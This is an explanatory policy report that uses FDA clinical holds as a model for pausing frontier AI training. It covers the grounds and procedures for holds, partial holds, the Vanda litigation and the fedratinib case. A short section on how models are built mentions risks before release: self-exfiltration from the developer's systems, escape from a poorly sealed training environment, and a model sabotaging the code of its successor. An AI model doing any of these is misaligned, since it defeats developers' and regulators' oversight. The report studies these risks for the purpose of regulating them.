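# FDA clinical holds as a model for pausing frontier AI training

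## What is a clinical hold, and why compare it with pausing AI training?

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay a proposed trial of an unapproved drug or suspend one already under way. During a hold, no new participants may receive the drug in that trial, and patients already taking it must stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

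Since 2023, academics, AI executives and White House officials have compared regulating advanced AI to regulating drugs, mostly thinking of the FDA's approval of finished medicines. The clinical hold is a less familiar FDA power that applies while a product is still in development. A government that wanted to pause the training of an AI model would also have to act during development.

### Getting an unapproved drug into a trial

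US law forbids a company to ship a drug across state lines until the FDA has approved an application to market it. But the company must test the drug in people to show that it deserves approval, and a large trial usually requires sending the drug to doctors in several states. The investigational new drug application, or IND, is technically how a sponsor obtains an exemption from the shipping ban, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, an introduction for drug developers.

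The sponsor is the company or researcher responsible for the trial. Its IND must include animal studies suggesting that the drug is reasonably safe to try in humans, and manufacturing records showing that the sponsor can make consistent batches. It must also include detailed protocols, so that reviewers can judge whether the early trials would expose anyone to unnecessary risk.

The sponsor then waits 30 days. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the IND takes effect automatically after that unless the FDA has told the sponsor that the trial is on clinical hold. The agency can clear a trial sooner, but the trial can begin after 30 days without explicit approval. Certain trials that dispense with informed consent are an exception and need the FDA's written authorisation first. Reviewers can send criticisms and requests for more data at any point,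 but these are only advice, and the sponsor doesn't have to respond unless they come with a hold order.

Trials of a new drug generally run in three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 is the first use in humans. Researchers closely monitor the participants, typically 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as doses rise. In Phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works in people with the disease, usually no more than several hundred of them. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people and provides the evidence for weighing benefit against risk. More people are thus exposed to the drug as researchers learn more about it. The FDA can impose a hold in any phase, for reasons such as unreasonable risk to participants or missing safety information.

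The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives an example of a trial the agency can put on hold. A sponsor plans to dose every participant at the same time with a product that has a high potential for sudden, unpredictable reactions. The FDA's objection is to the dosing plan rather than the product, and the sponsor can presumably meet it by staggering the doses.

The FDA is now trying to make holds rarer. In September 2026 it opened a pilot programme that pairs drug companies with research institutions and lets reviewers look at parts of an application before the formal filing, so that problems surface before they can cause a hold (FDA, 2026). It justified the programme partly by the speed of first-in-human trials in China and Australia. In August, *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) described a design that left the 30-day review unchanged. The programme therefore aims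 to speed up the stage before that review, and the FDA keeps its power to stop a trial.

### How a frontier model is made, and where harm could start

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds a huge amount of text and other data through the model, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. This can take weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

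The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as proving a theorem, writing a program or giving a helpful reply, and a person or an automated grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Much of this training now takes place in simulated workplaces, where the model runs code and uses software over many steps.

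Throughout both stages, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Each checkpoint is a usable model that staff can test, use, or resume training from after an interruption. Stopping a run therefore doesn't have to destroy what it has already produced, although idle chips are expensive.

Once a checkpoint is good enough, the developer usually begins internal deployment, meaning its own employees use the model, including for AI research. It then releases the model to the public through an app, a paid interface or a download of the weights. Release can come months after training ends. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified in May 2023 that the company had spent well over six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and release (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). The developer can begin work on a scale-up, a substantially larger or more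 capable successor, before it releases the current model.

The public gets access to the model only at the last of these steps, but several kinds of harm could occur earlier. During pretraining, the model has no tools for acting on the outside world, and the main danger is theft. Anyone who copies a capable checkpoint has the model without the safeguards the developer meant to add later.

Reinforcement learning carries a different risk because the model is now running programs, and it could reach real computers if its practice environment is not properly sealed off. Safety testing carries the same risk, perhaps to a greater degree, because testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had checked whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself out of the developer's systems. A safety review just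 before release would come too late for a model that could do that.

Before release, internal deployment probably gives a model the most opportunity to cause harm. Employees may give the model access to the company's code and computing power, and outsiders may not know that it exists. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei wrote that AI had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some of that code goes into building the next model, so a flaw in one model, or sabotage by it, could affect its successor before any customer had used either.

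### The FDA comparison since 2023

The best-known comparison with the FDA came at the hearing where Altman testified. Senator John Kennedy asked three witnesses to name, in plain English, the rules they would write. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and emeritus professor, began by proposing a safety review like the FDA's "prior to widespread deployment", reasoning that someone should look over a product before it goes to 100 million people. He wanted developers to make a safety case arguing that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outsiders to examine it. He also wanted an agency that could recall products.

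Altman proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The word "effort" might cover a training run, but he then described tests a model would have to pass before deployment. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published the conclusions of a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others on what AI policy could learn from the FDA. The institute called "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It also considered premarket approval potentially the most powerful point of intervention, because companies have a strong reason to cooperate when they need the regulator's approval to sell, and the FDA has less leverage once a drug is on the market.

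The difficulty was deciding what to approve. A regulator can test an AI product built for one use against that use, but for the general-purpose model underneath, it would have to identify the whole range of possible harms in advance, which the group thought might be intractable. In a fuller report, the AI Now Institute added that drug regulators can judge whether a drug works by using an agreed end point, whereas makers of general-purpose systems seldom make specific claims that anyone could check.

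In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and his colleague Carson Ezell complained that the debate had relied largely on vague metaphors. They defined approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to its next activity. They doubted that such a regime would suit frontier AI without changes.

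In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that White House officials were studying a possible executive order under which risky new AI models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). The concern was that models like Anthropic's Mythos posed a cyber risk to business and government networks, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

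The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. Under it, the government asks developers for up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Developers take part voluntarily and the order creates no power to block a release, so the resemblance to the FDA's 30 days is superficial. A drug sponsor has to wait, and the FDA can stop the trial before the time is up.

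Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). "Development" includes training, so the clause covers training as well as release. In Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), a commentator who works for a proponent of FDA-style review wrote that the order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI. That slightly overstates the clause, which only denies that the order itself creates such a power. Congress could still create one. In July, however, the administration's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said that it would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

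Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for binding regulation in his June essay. He likened frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed, and he chose the Federal Aviation Administration as the regulator to copy. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to submit their models to outside testing for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Later in the essay he complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline and that a flood of AI-designed candidates would jam it, which may partly explain his coolness towards the FDA.

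### Approving a product and holding its development

Marcus, Hassett and Amodei all drew mainly on the same part of the FDA's work, its decision on whether a finished product may go on sale. Marcus and Amodei would also let a regulator act after release, and Amodei would require developers to guard their weights against theft and report serious safety incidents promptly. But in all three versions, the regulator could refuse a model's release, not its training. Carpenter and Ezell cite proposals that start earlier, by licensing the development of models or the operation of large data centres, and a regulator under their definition could hold a veto at any stage. Officials and executives, however, have mostly discussed a power to block release, which could not by itself stop a training run.

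A clinical trial can go ahead unless the FDA imposes a hold, and the agency can lift the hold if the sponsor corrects the problem. Marketing approval comes later and has the opposite default, since the sponsor can't sell the drug until it has submitted a large body of evidence and the FDA has approved it.

A hold also requires a narrower judgement than approval does. A reviewer deciding whether to hold an early trial has to judge whether it is reasonable, on present evidence, to give the drug to the next few dozen people, not whether the drug will prove worth having. For AI, officials would ask whether a developer may take its next step, such as more reinforcement learning or a scale-up, given the test results from the latest checkpoint. They would not have to foresee every use of a general-purpose model, a task the AI Now group thought might be intractable, but they would still have to know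 which dangers to test for.

A literal copy of the hold might still come too late. The FDA gets involved when a sponsor wants to test a drug in humans. Chemists can make a compound and test it in cell cultures and laboratory animals without an IND, and a clinical hold does not stop them. Under the same approach, an AI developer could pretrain any model it liked, and the regulator would step in at internal deployment, the nearest equivalent to the first human trial. That would be early enough to catch careless use inside the company, but not to prevent someone from stealing a checkpoint before then or the model from reaching outside systems during reinforcement learning. A government worried about those risks would need a power that starts earlier in development than the FDA's does.

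A hold on AI training would also need a legal basis, such as a requirement that developers get permission before training. The FDA can hold a drug trial because the trial would be unlawful without the exemption that an investigational new drug application (IND) provides. No equivalent federal ban applies to training an AI model, so developers have no permission that a regulator could withhold or suspend.

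## On what grounds can the FDA stop a trial, in whole or in part?

Section 505(i)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA suspend the exemption that makes a drug trial lawful. Vanda Pharmaceuticals, a drug company, challenged one such hold in Judge John Bates's Washington court. In his 2020 opinion, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (reproduced on FindLaw), Bates wrote that the FDA may impose a hold at any time. It must specify the basis, but it doesn't have to hear the sponsor's counterarguments first.

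Bates noted that a primary purpose of the system is to keep trials from posing an unreasonable risk to participants. The detailed rules are in 21 CFR 312.42, a regulation the FDA issued in 1987 and last amended in 2009, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

### The grounds for a hold

For a Phase 1 trial, the FDA may order a hold if it finds any of the following:

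- The trial exposes participants, or would expose them, to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators, meaning the doctors who run the trial, lack the scientific training and experience to do so.
- The investigator brochure, in which the sponsor sets out for those doctors what it knows about the drug, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
- The IND doesn't contain enough of the required information to assess the risks to participants.
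- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease but excludes men or women who have it because the drug might harm their fertility or their future children.

The word "unreasonable" means that the FDA can allow trials of dangerous drugs. A side effect that would rule out a pill for travel sickness may be acceptable in a drug for advanced leukaemia.

Unlike the other grounds, the rule about excluding patients serves fair access to trials more than safety. FDA's *Clinical hold for products intended for life threatening conditions* (2000) added it in June 2000. The rule has exceptions, for instance when a second trial of the drug is open to the people the first excludes.

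The FDA can impose a hold solely because information is missing, without showing that the drug is dangerous. It is enough that reviewers can't tell from the sponsor's filing how dangerous the drug is. In *Clinical Hold Decision*, an older description of the process, the FDA explained that its drug centre uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study can go ahead without unreasonable risk.

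Several of the examples the FDA gives sponsors involve no known harm. A product may contain impurities that the sponsor hasn't characterised well enough for anyone to judge whether they are hazardous. The animal studies may not support the planned dose, how the drug will be given, or the length of the trial. The sponsor may be relying on a poor-quality toxicology study with a warning sign that nobody has properly followed up. Other examples involve a known hazard, such as a protocol whose safety checks don't account for side effects seen earlier.

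The sponsor therefore bears the burden of producing evidence. Bates wrote that Vanda's submission had to stand on its own merits, and that the FDA could lawfully impose a hold if the submission did not contain sufficient information. Under the regulations, the kind, duration and scope of animal testing required depend on the proposed trial, so a company that wants to dose people for a year has to submit more evidence than a company that wants to dose them for a month. If AI developers worked under a similar rule, a regulator could stop a training run because the developer had not done the necessary tests, without having to find a dangerous result itself.

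The FDA also has the burden of acting in time. Trials start by default, so a gap in the evidence won't stop one until a reviewer notices it. The agency can still order a hold later, but by then some participants may have taken the drug.

In Phases 2 and 3, the FDA can stop a trial on any of these grounds, or because its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". The FDA responded to public comments on the rule in its 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Several commenters had argued that the agency should not stop a trial for scientific weakness alone, and one thought it wrong to interrupt an expensive study without a well-founded fear for participants' safety. Another commenter wanted the design requirement to apply in Phase 1 as well, arguing that nobody can judge whether a study is safe without judging whether it is scientifically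 sound.

The FDA applied the design ground only to the later phases. It reasoned that if a trial can't answer its own question, participants take risks for nothing and the sponsor spends time on data that could never support approval. It chose the word "clearly" to place a substantial burden on itself, so that reviewers would not order holds over trivial or easily corrected flaws. The agency left Phase 1 study design to sponsors because it didn't want to impede innovation so early. It conceded that this might let some poorly designed studies go ahead, but thought that unlikely and not very dangerous, since reviewers would still check each study for safety.

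Further grounds apply to trials that aren't "adequate and well-controlled", which roughly means rigorous enough to show whether a drug works. The FDA can stop such a trial if it is drawing patients away from a rigorous one, if there isn't enough of the drug for both, or if rigorous trials already strongly suggest that the drug is ineffective. It can also do so if another drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk for the same patients, or if the FDA commissioner invokes the public interest. When the reason is competition for patients, a shortage or a better alternative, the agency ordinarily intends to stop only new enrolment, so that people already taking the drug can continue.

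The FDA applies a separate test to expanded access programmes, which give patients an unapproved drug mainly as treatment. It can put a programme on hold if the programme doesn't meet the conditions for expanded access.

Some problems that aren't on the list can still lead to a hold. For example, the regulation lists poor manufacturing as a reason to terminate an IND but not as a reason for a hold. The FDA explained in 1987 that it would still order a hold if poor manufacturing put participants at unreasonable and significant risk.

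The FDA may also impose a hold when it has credible evidence that an investigator has seriously violated the rules for trials or submitted false information (*The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct*, 2004). The legal basis is again the risk to participants, so the FDA would have to think the hold necessary to protect them. It uses holds in these cases because its other enforcement actions against an investigator may take too long. The hold can extend to other trials that directly involve the same person. The 2004 document is only advisory, according to the archived text in FDA's *Guidance for Industry and Clinical Investigators*, but the underlying regulation is binding.

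### How the agency imposes one

Reviewers who find a problem that could justify a hold must first try to resolve it with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026) sets out the steps for staff at the agency's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies.

For a new IND, the review team aims to request any missing information by day 21, if it has the resources. That leaves nine days for the sponsor to reply and the reviewers to read the answer. The branch chief for the relevant discipline has to agree that a concern could justify a hold before anyone raises that possibility with the sponsor. The project manager then sends the team's recommendation at least two business days before the deadline to the director of the clinical division, who decides.

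Under the regulation, the director of a review division, or someone acting on the director's behalf, decides whether to impose a hold on a trial of a drug or biologic. The director is a fairly senior scientific manager but ranks well below the commissioner. In January 2026 the biologics centre removed a step in which staff notified senior leadership of holds. A hold can therefore stop a company's most important trial without any political appointee's approval.

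The FDA can order a hold by telephone or email, and the hold takes effect immediately. In that message, the agency must identify the studies it is stopping and briefly explain why. It must then send a written explanation as soon as possible and within 30 days. Letters from the FDA's biologics centre also list the steps the sponsor should take to address each problem.

If staff at the centre can't reach the sponsor, they may impose the hold without discussing the matter first. They can arrange a call afterwards to clarify the reasons, but the sponsor isn't supposed to dispute them on that call. The sponsor can ask the agency to reconsider through a separate process.

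The FDA can also stop a trial because of a fault in a document the sponsor has never seen. Suppliers sometimes submit confidential technical information to the FDA in a master file, which a sponsor can refer to in its own application. If the file is inadequate, the FDA's biologics centre may tell the sponsor the general subject of the problem, but it gives the details only to the supplier. The sponsor cannot respond to the FDA until the supplier fixes the file.

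Once the order is in force, it often matters whether the FDA makes an exception for patients already on the drug, because some of them may have no other treatment that works.

### The safeguards that the FDA refused in 1987

Some commenters on the draft regulation thought this procedure much too loose. One complained that the promise to discuss problems beforehand could mean anything from a casual attempt at a phone call to a formal meeting. This commenter wanted 48 hours' notice of a hold for safety reasons, longer notice of any other hold, and a right to speak to the responsible official before the order took effect. Another accepted immediate holds where participants' safety or rights were at stake, but argued that any other hold should wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing.

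The FDA turned all of this down. It said it needed to act quickly and informally because its reviewers had only 30 days to decide whether a trial should begin, and a sponsor could significantly change the direction or scope of a trial under way without advance notice. The agency would make a good-faith effort to resolve problems before imposing a hold, but how it did so would depend on how imminent the danger was and who was available. It declined to set a notice period in advance.

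This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because sponsors benefit from a system in which trials start automatically, and long notice periods would have made that system hard to run safely. If every contested hold had to wait for a hearing, reviewers with doubts would probably have wanted to require explicit permission before a trial could start.

The agency did accept some smaller requests. It wrote into the rule its existing practice of explaining a hold briefly at first and more fully in writing. It also agreed that officials acting for the division director could lift a hold, and could do so by telephone.

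Another commenter worried that the FDA might halt a study with six investigators because one of them was unqualified. The agency replied that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part of the study, and it added the requirement to specify which studies an order covers. But it gave itself 30 days to provide the written explanation, instead of the 15 it had first proposed.

Sponsors have much more protection when the FDA wants to terminate an IND. The agency must normally propose the termination in writing and give the sponsor 30 days to respond. If it rejects the response, it must offer a hearing. It can skip these steps only when continuing the trial would present an immediate and substantial danger to people's health, and even then the sponsor is entitled to a hearing afterwards. The FDA generally tries informal discussion or a hold before it moves to terminate.

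A hold has no expiry date, and the sponsor may not resume the trial until the FDA notifies it that the hold is over. This weakens the case for the lighter procedure, which makes sense if holds are temporary.

### Partial holds

Under the definition used by the FDA's biologics centre, a partial hold delays or suspends only part of the clinical work under an IND, such as one study or part of a protocol, and the rest may proceed. The agency can use one to restrict who enters a trial, how much of the drug they receive or how long they take it.

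A hold in April 2022 combined two of these restrictions. The biotechnology company Curis was testing emavusertib in people with acute myeloid leukaemia or a related bone-marrow disorder whose disease had relapsed or had not responded to earlier treatment. One patient with leukaemia had died after developing several conditions, including rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Researchers already knew that the drug could cause rhabdomyolysis severe enough to limit the dose. The FDA stopped new enrolment but let patients who were benefiting continue at 300 mg twice daily or less, according to OncLive's *FDA Places Partial Clinical Hold on Study Evaluating Emavusertib in Relapsed/Refractory AML*.

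By the previous December, 49 patients had received doses of 200 mg to 500 mg twice daily. Curis had already settled on 300 mg for Phase 2, so the FDA's ceiling matched the company's own choice. The agency still asked how Curis had determined the dose and requested more data on the death and on rhabdomyolysis. Curis also stopped enrolling new patients in a separate lymphoma trial, which the hold did not cover, until the matter was resolved.

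In February 2026 the FDA placed a partial hold on MacroGenics' trial of lorigerlimab, an antibody for gynaecological cancers, barring new patients but allowing those already enrolled to stay on the drug. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* (2026) reports that four of the 41 people enrolled by then had suffered very serious adverse events. Two had dangerously low platelet counts and one had inflammation of the heart muscle. The fourth had a severe shortage of white blood cells and septic shock, and died.

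MacroGenics had already paused enrolment and told the FDA so before the order. The company could have ended its own pause whenever it liked, but after the hold it needed the agency's agreement to start again. An AI developer's decision to delay a training run differs from a government order to do so in the same way.

If a company reports that it has halted a study for safety reasons and is investigating, staff at the biologics centre may impose a hold without first trying to resolve the problem. The centre added this policy in 2023.

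In both cancer trials, the FDA treated new and existing patients differently. Someone kept from enrolling loses only the chance of a benefit and avoids a risk that nobody yet understands. But for a patient whose cancer is responding, stopping the drug could be more dangerous than continuing it. Ending all treatment would have been simpler to enforce, but it might have harmed some of the patients it was meant to protect.

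### Vanda's fight over a dog study

The partial hold that led to Bates's opinion concerned how long a trial could last. Vanda wanted to test tradipitant as a treatment for gastroparesis, a chronic digestive disorder that causes nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain but isn't fatal. In its September 2016 IND, Vanda proposed a four-week trial and submitted toxicity studies lasting six months in rats and three months in dogs. The FDA let the trial go ahead.

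In April 2018 Vanda asked to extend the trial by 12 months. The FDA refused because it had not received a nine-month toxicity study in a non-rodent animal. Vanda then proposed an eight-week extension, which would keep total treatment to about three months, and the agency accepted. The company proposed a 12-month extension twice more that year. In December the reviewers consulted an FDA medical policy council, which agreed with them, and on 19 December the agency formally imposed a partial hold on the long trial.

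In the hold letter, the FDA said it had insufficient information to assess the risks to participants, because Vanda lacked adequate animal data to support trials longer than three months. The same data had been sufficient for shorter trials.

Vanda sued in February 2019, arguing that the FDA had not given an adequate scientific basis for the hold and had treated a guidance document as law. The FDA had adopted the document, an international guideline on animal testing, as non-binding advice, but the hold letter described nine-month studies as "required" under it. Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *Tradipitant Vanda Complaint* (2019) alleges that the agency had never determined that tradipitant posed an unreasonable risk that warranted the longer study, and had identified no statute or regulation that required it. Vanda also objected that the study would waste dogs' lives.

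Just over a week later, the FDA asked the court to send the decision back so that it could explain itself properly. Bates agreed, to "allow FDA to cure its mistakes". The agency came back with the same decision and a much longer justification. It now explained that the existing studies in animals other than rodents showed troubling signs of toxicity, and that it needed to know whether these would get worse with longer dosing. It also defended nine months as a scientific minimum for long trials in general, arguing that some toxic effects appear only in longer studies.

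Vanda called this an excuse made up after the event, but on 31 January 2020 Bates ruled for the FDA. The agency's records showed that officials had been discussing the findings in dogs in December 2018, before the lawsuit, so the new explanation expanded on the old one. Vanda also complained that the FDA had added studies to the record that supported its side while ignoring others. Bates replied that Vanda could have submitted its evidence with a written request to lift the hold, which the FDA would have had to answer within 30 days, but had chosen not to.

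Bates accepted that some of the FDA's earlier comments had suggested the guidance document was a requirement. But even the first hold letter had cited the regulation as the legal basis for the hold (Mezher, 2020, *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit*). So the FDA could use the guidance to inform its scientific judgement while relying on the regulation for its authority. Vanda also doubted whether animal studies predict effects in people. Bates answered that Congress and the FDA had built that assumption into the statute and the regulations, and that a company that disagreed should take that up with them.

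Judges seldom overrule the FDA on science. Koblitz (2020), in *Paw Shucks*, an analysis on a food and drug law blog, judged it almost impossible to overcome that deference without clear error or malfeasance. The blog had predicted the outcome a year earlier, including that Vanda would still need the dog study after the litigation. The lawsuit did make the agency explain its reasons fully. A company may therefore have some success in court if it challenges a poor explanation from the FDA, but its prospects are much poorer if it challenges the agency's reading of the evidence.

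Courts occasionally overrule a hold. In 2016 another federal judge lifted one so that a patient with an incurable brain tumour could receive treatment at the Burzynski Research Institute in Houston, according to Brennan (2016), in *Judge Overrules FDA, Allows Trial for Terminally Ill Patient at Questionable Clinic*. The FDA had sent the institute numerous warning letters. The judge's order covered that patient's treatment but did not allow the trial as a whole to proceed, so it is a weak precedent for a company like Vanda.

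Vanda eventually did better by negotiating. It was also developing tradipitant for motion sickness, and the FDA had imposed another partial hold on that work, limiting one protocol to 90 doses. In 2025 the two sides agreed to settle several disputes, with Vanda agreeing to drop two lawsuits, including one over a partial hold on tradipitant, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes*.

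The FDA removed the 90-dose limit that December, after a formal dispute process and a fresh review by senior staff (The Pharma Letter, *US regulator lifts dosing cap on tradipitant studies for motion sickness*, 2025). The dispute was over how to classify motion sickness, and the agency came to accept Vanda's view that it is a short-lived reaction to particular events, not a chronic or recurring illness (American Pharmaceutical Review, *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*). Since people would take the drug only for those events, the FDA no longer wanted a further six-month study in dogs. Later that month it approved tradipitant under the name Nereus, the first new drug treatment for motion sickness in more than 40 years, according to BioWorld.

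On 27 April 2026 Vanda sued the FDA again, this time over a partial hold that prevents it from studying the drug's long-term safety in people with gastroparesis, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026). The FDA gave two reasons for the hold, and Vanda disputes both.

A partial hold can apply to one use of a drug, at one dose or for one length of time, without affecting the others. Vanda, for example, can sell a drug to travellers but can't run a long study of it in patients with gastroparesis. Those patients might take the drug for a year, while a traveller takes only an occasional dose.

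## How does a sponsor get a hold lifted?

Under the regulation in the eCFR, a sponsor can end a hold by correcting the problems the FDA cited or by otherwise satisfying the agency that the trial can go ahead. The second route leaves room for persuasion, as Vanda found in the motion-sickness dispute.

### The complete response

The sponsor works from the hold letter, in which the FDA explains each deficiency. Reviewers sometimes raise other concerns in the same letter. They should mark these as separate from the hold, and the sponsor should answer them in a separate submission.

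A complete response addresses every hold issue in the letter. In its guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to type "CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE" in large, bold letters at the top of the cover letter, but the FDA decides whether the response is complete. Its biologics centre considers a response complete if reviewers have enough information to decide whether to lift or continue the hold. A sponsor can also send a partial response and promise more data later, but the centre doesn't have to make a decision based on a partial response.

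### The 30-day clock

Once the FDA receives a complete response and a written request to lift the hold, it must reply in writing within 30 calendar days and give its reasons. Congress created this duty in 1997, and the FDA added it to the regulation in 1998.

If reviewers find the response incomplete, they must tell the sponsor within 30 days of receiving it and explain what is missing. The 30-day period for a decision starts only when the FDA has the missing information. If the sponsor sends more information during the review, the FDA can consider it in the time remaining or start a new 30-day period.

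At the biologics centre, the division director can lift the hold, continue it or change it to a partial hold, and one letter can combine these outcomes. A hold may continue because the sponsor's response leaves an original problem unresolved, or because reviewers have found a new one. If the trial had already started when the hold began, staff try to resolve any remaining problems with the sponsor before the deadline.

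The sponsor may not resume the trial merely because the 30 days have passed, even though most new trials may begin if the FDA doesn't respond. The difference makes sense because reviewers have already identified a particular danger or gap in the evidence, which a missed deadline doesn't fix. But the FDA's delay hurts the sponsor and any patients who would have benefited from the drug. The guidance offers a sponsor in this position only a telephone call about the status of the review.

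The FDA usually meets the deadline. Drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviews, and in return the agency aims to answer at least 90% of complete responses within 30 days. It received 239 responses to holds in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to preliminary figures in FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. By the end of that September, it had answered 197 on time, 25 were overdue, and 17 were still within their 30 days. It had therefore met the deadline for 89% of the responses then due, and could reach 90% if it answered the other 17 in time. In fiscal 2024 it answered 263 of 288 on time, or 91%.

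These figures measure how quickly the FDA replied and don't show how often it lifted the hold. They also exclude the time sponsors spent preparing their responses, which can be much longer than the review.

### Appeals, inactive status and termination

A sponsor that disagrees with the reasons for a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. If the complaint is about procedure, such as a late reply or trouble arranging a meeting, the sponsor should first take it to the division reviewing the drug and then, if necessary, to an ombudsman.

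In a scientific or medical dispute, the sponsor starts with the reviewers and can request a meeting with them and their managers. It may bring its own consultants and suggest that the FDA invite outside experts, but the agency decides whether to invite them. The FDA can also refer a major question of scientific or medical policy to a standing advisory committee. The trial remains stopped during an appeal, so appealing is unattractive to a company that could satisfy the reviewers sooner.

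Formal appeals are rare. The FDA counted seven responses to major disputes in fiscal 2025, down from 16 the year before and 35 in fiscal 2020. Those totals aren't limited to disputes over holds, but even if all seven had concerned holds, ordinary hold responses would have outnumbered them 34 to 1. Sponsors seem to prefer giving the FDA what it wants or arguing informally.

If every study under an IND has been on hold for a year or more, the FDA may place the IND on inactive status. The sponsor can request this, or the agency can propose it and give the sponsor 30 days to object. Once the IND is inactive, the sponsor must notify the investigators and have all stocks of the drug returned or otherwise disposed of, but it no longer has to file annual reports. To resume studies, it must submit a plan for the coming year and protocols. The FDA has 30 days to review these and can impose another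 hold.

Under eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*, the FDA can terminate an IND that stays inactive for five years or more. It can also propose to terminate an IND if the sponsor continues a trial despite a hold, makes false statements in its filings, or fails to promptly report serious and unexpected side effects. A sponsor that doesn't respond to the proposal within 30 days loses the IND, and must then end all the trials and recall or dispose of any unused drug.

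The FDA can reinstate an IND after an emergency termination if the sponsor submits evidence that the danger is gone, but a hold is far easier to recover from.

### What sponsors change

The contents of a complete response depend on what was wrong. *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, an introduction for drug developers from the US National Institutes of Health, says that sponsors may need to run additional studies, modify their manufacturing, revise the trial design, improve staff training or add safety measures.

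New animal studies can be slow. The dog study the FDA wanted from Vanda would have taken at least nine months, however quickly the reviewers worked. Manufacturing problems can also require laboratory work. If the FDA is concerned about impurities in a gene therapy, for example, the sponsor may have to test them or change how it makes the product.

Other problems are in the plan for treating participants, and the sponsor can address them by rewriting the protocol, for example to lower the dose, exclude people at particular risk or monitor everyone more closely. Inadequate monitoring is often so easy to correct that the sponsor and the FDA can resolve it by discussion before a hold becomes necessary.

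Sponsors also rewrite protocols after deaths. In 2014, a Phase 1 trial of JCAR015, an experimental leukaemia treatment, went on hold after two patients died of cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous overreaction of the immune system. The FDA lifted the hold after changes to the dosing and eligibility rules, according to The Hospitalist.

A sponsor can prepare a new protocol within days, but it may protect patients only if the sponsor has correctly understood what went wrong. An animal study can show that the sponsor's explanation is wrong before anyone else takes the drug. If the sponsor only changes the protocol, its explanation may not be properly tested until the next patients take the drug.

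### Fedratinib: released with the cause still in dispute

Fedratinib is a drug for myelofibrosis, a blood cancer that scars the bone marrow and often enlarges the spleen. By mid-2013 the drug company Sanofi had nearly finished developing it and was discussing applying for marketing approval with the FDA. In a Phase 3 trial of 289 patients, the spleen shrank by at least 35% in about 37% of those who took 400 mg a day, compared with 1% of those on a placebo.

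On 15 November 2013, the FDA put all studies of fedratinib on hold. In *Cross-Discipline Team Leader Review*, Robie-Suh (2019), who led the FDA team that later assessed the drug, attributes the hold to heart failure and Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder that is caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) and needs immediate treatment.

Sanofi responded three days later. It agreed that the hold should remain, citing "the lack of sufficient information available to minimize the risk of significant toxicity", and abandoned the drug. The 144 people still taking fedratinib in the Phase 3 trial had to stop permanently, and the researchers offered them thiamine supplements.

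A smaller company, Impact Biomedicines, bought fedratinib in November 2016. In May 2017 it met with the FDA, which recommended that it review every possible case of Wernicke's or heart-muscle disease in detail and evaluate thiamine levels in people taking the drug. Impact submitted its complete response on 20 July 2017, and the FDA lifted the hold 29 days later, on 18 August. The hold had lasted three years and nine months, and for the first three years the drug belonged to a company that had stopped developing it.

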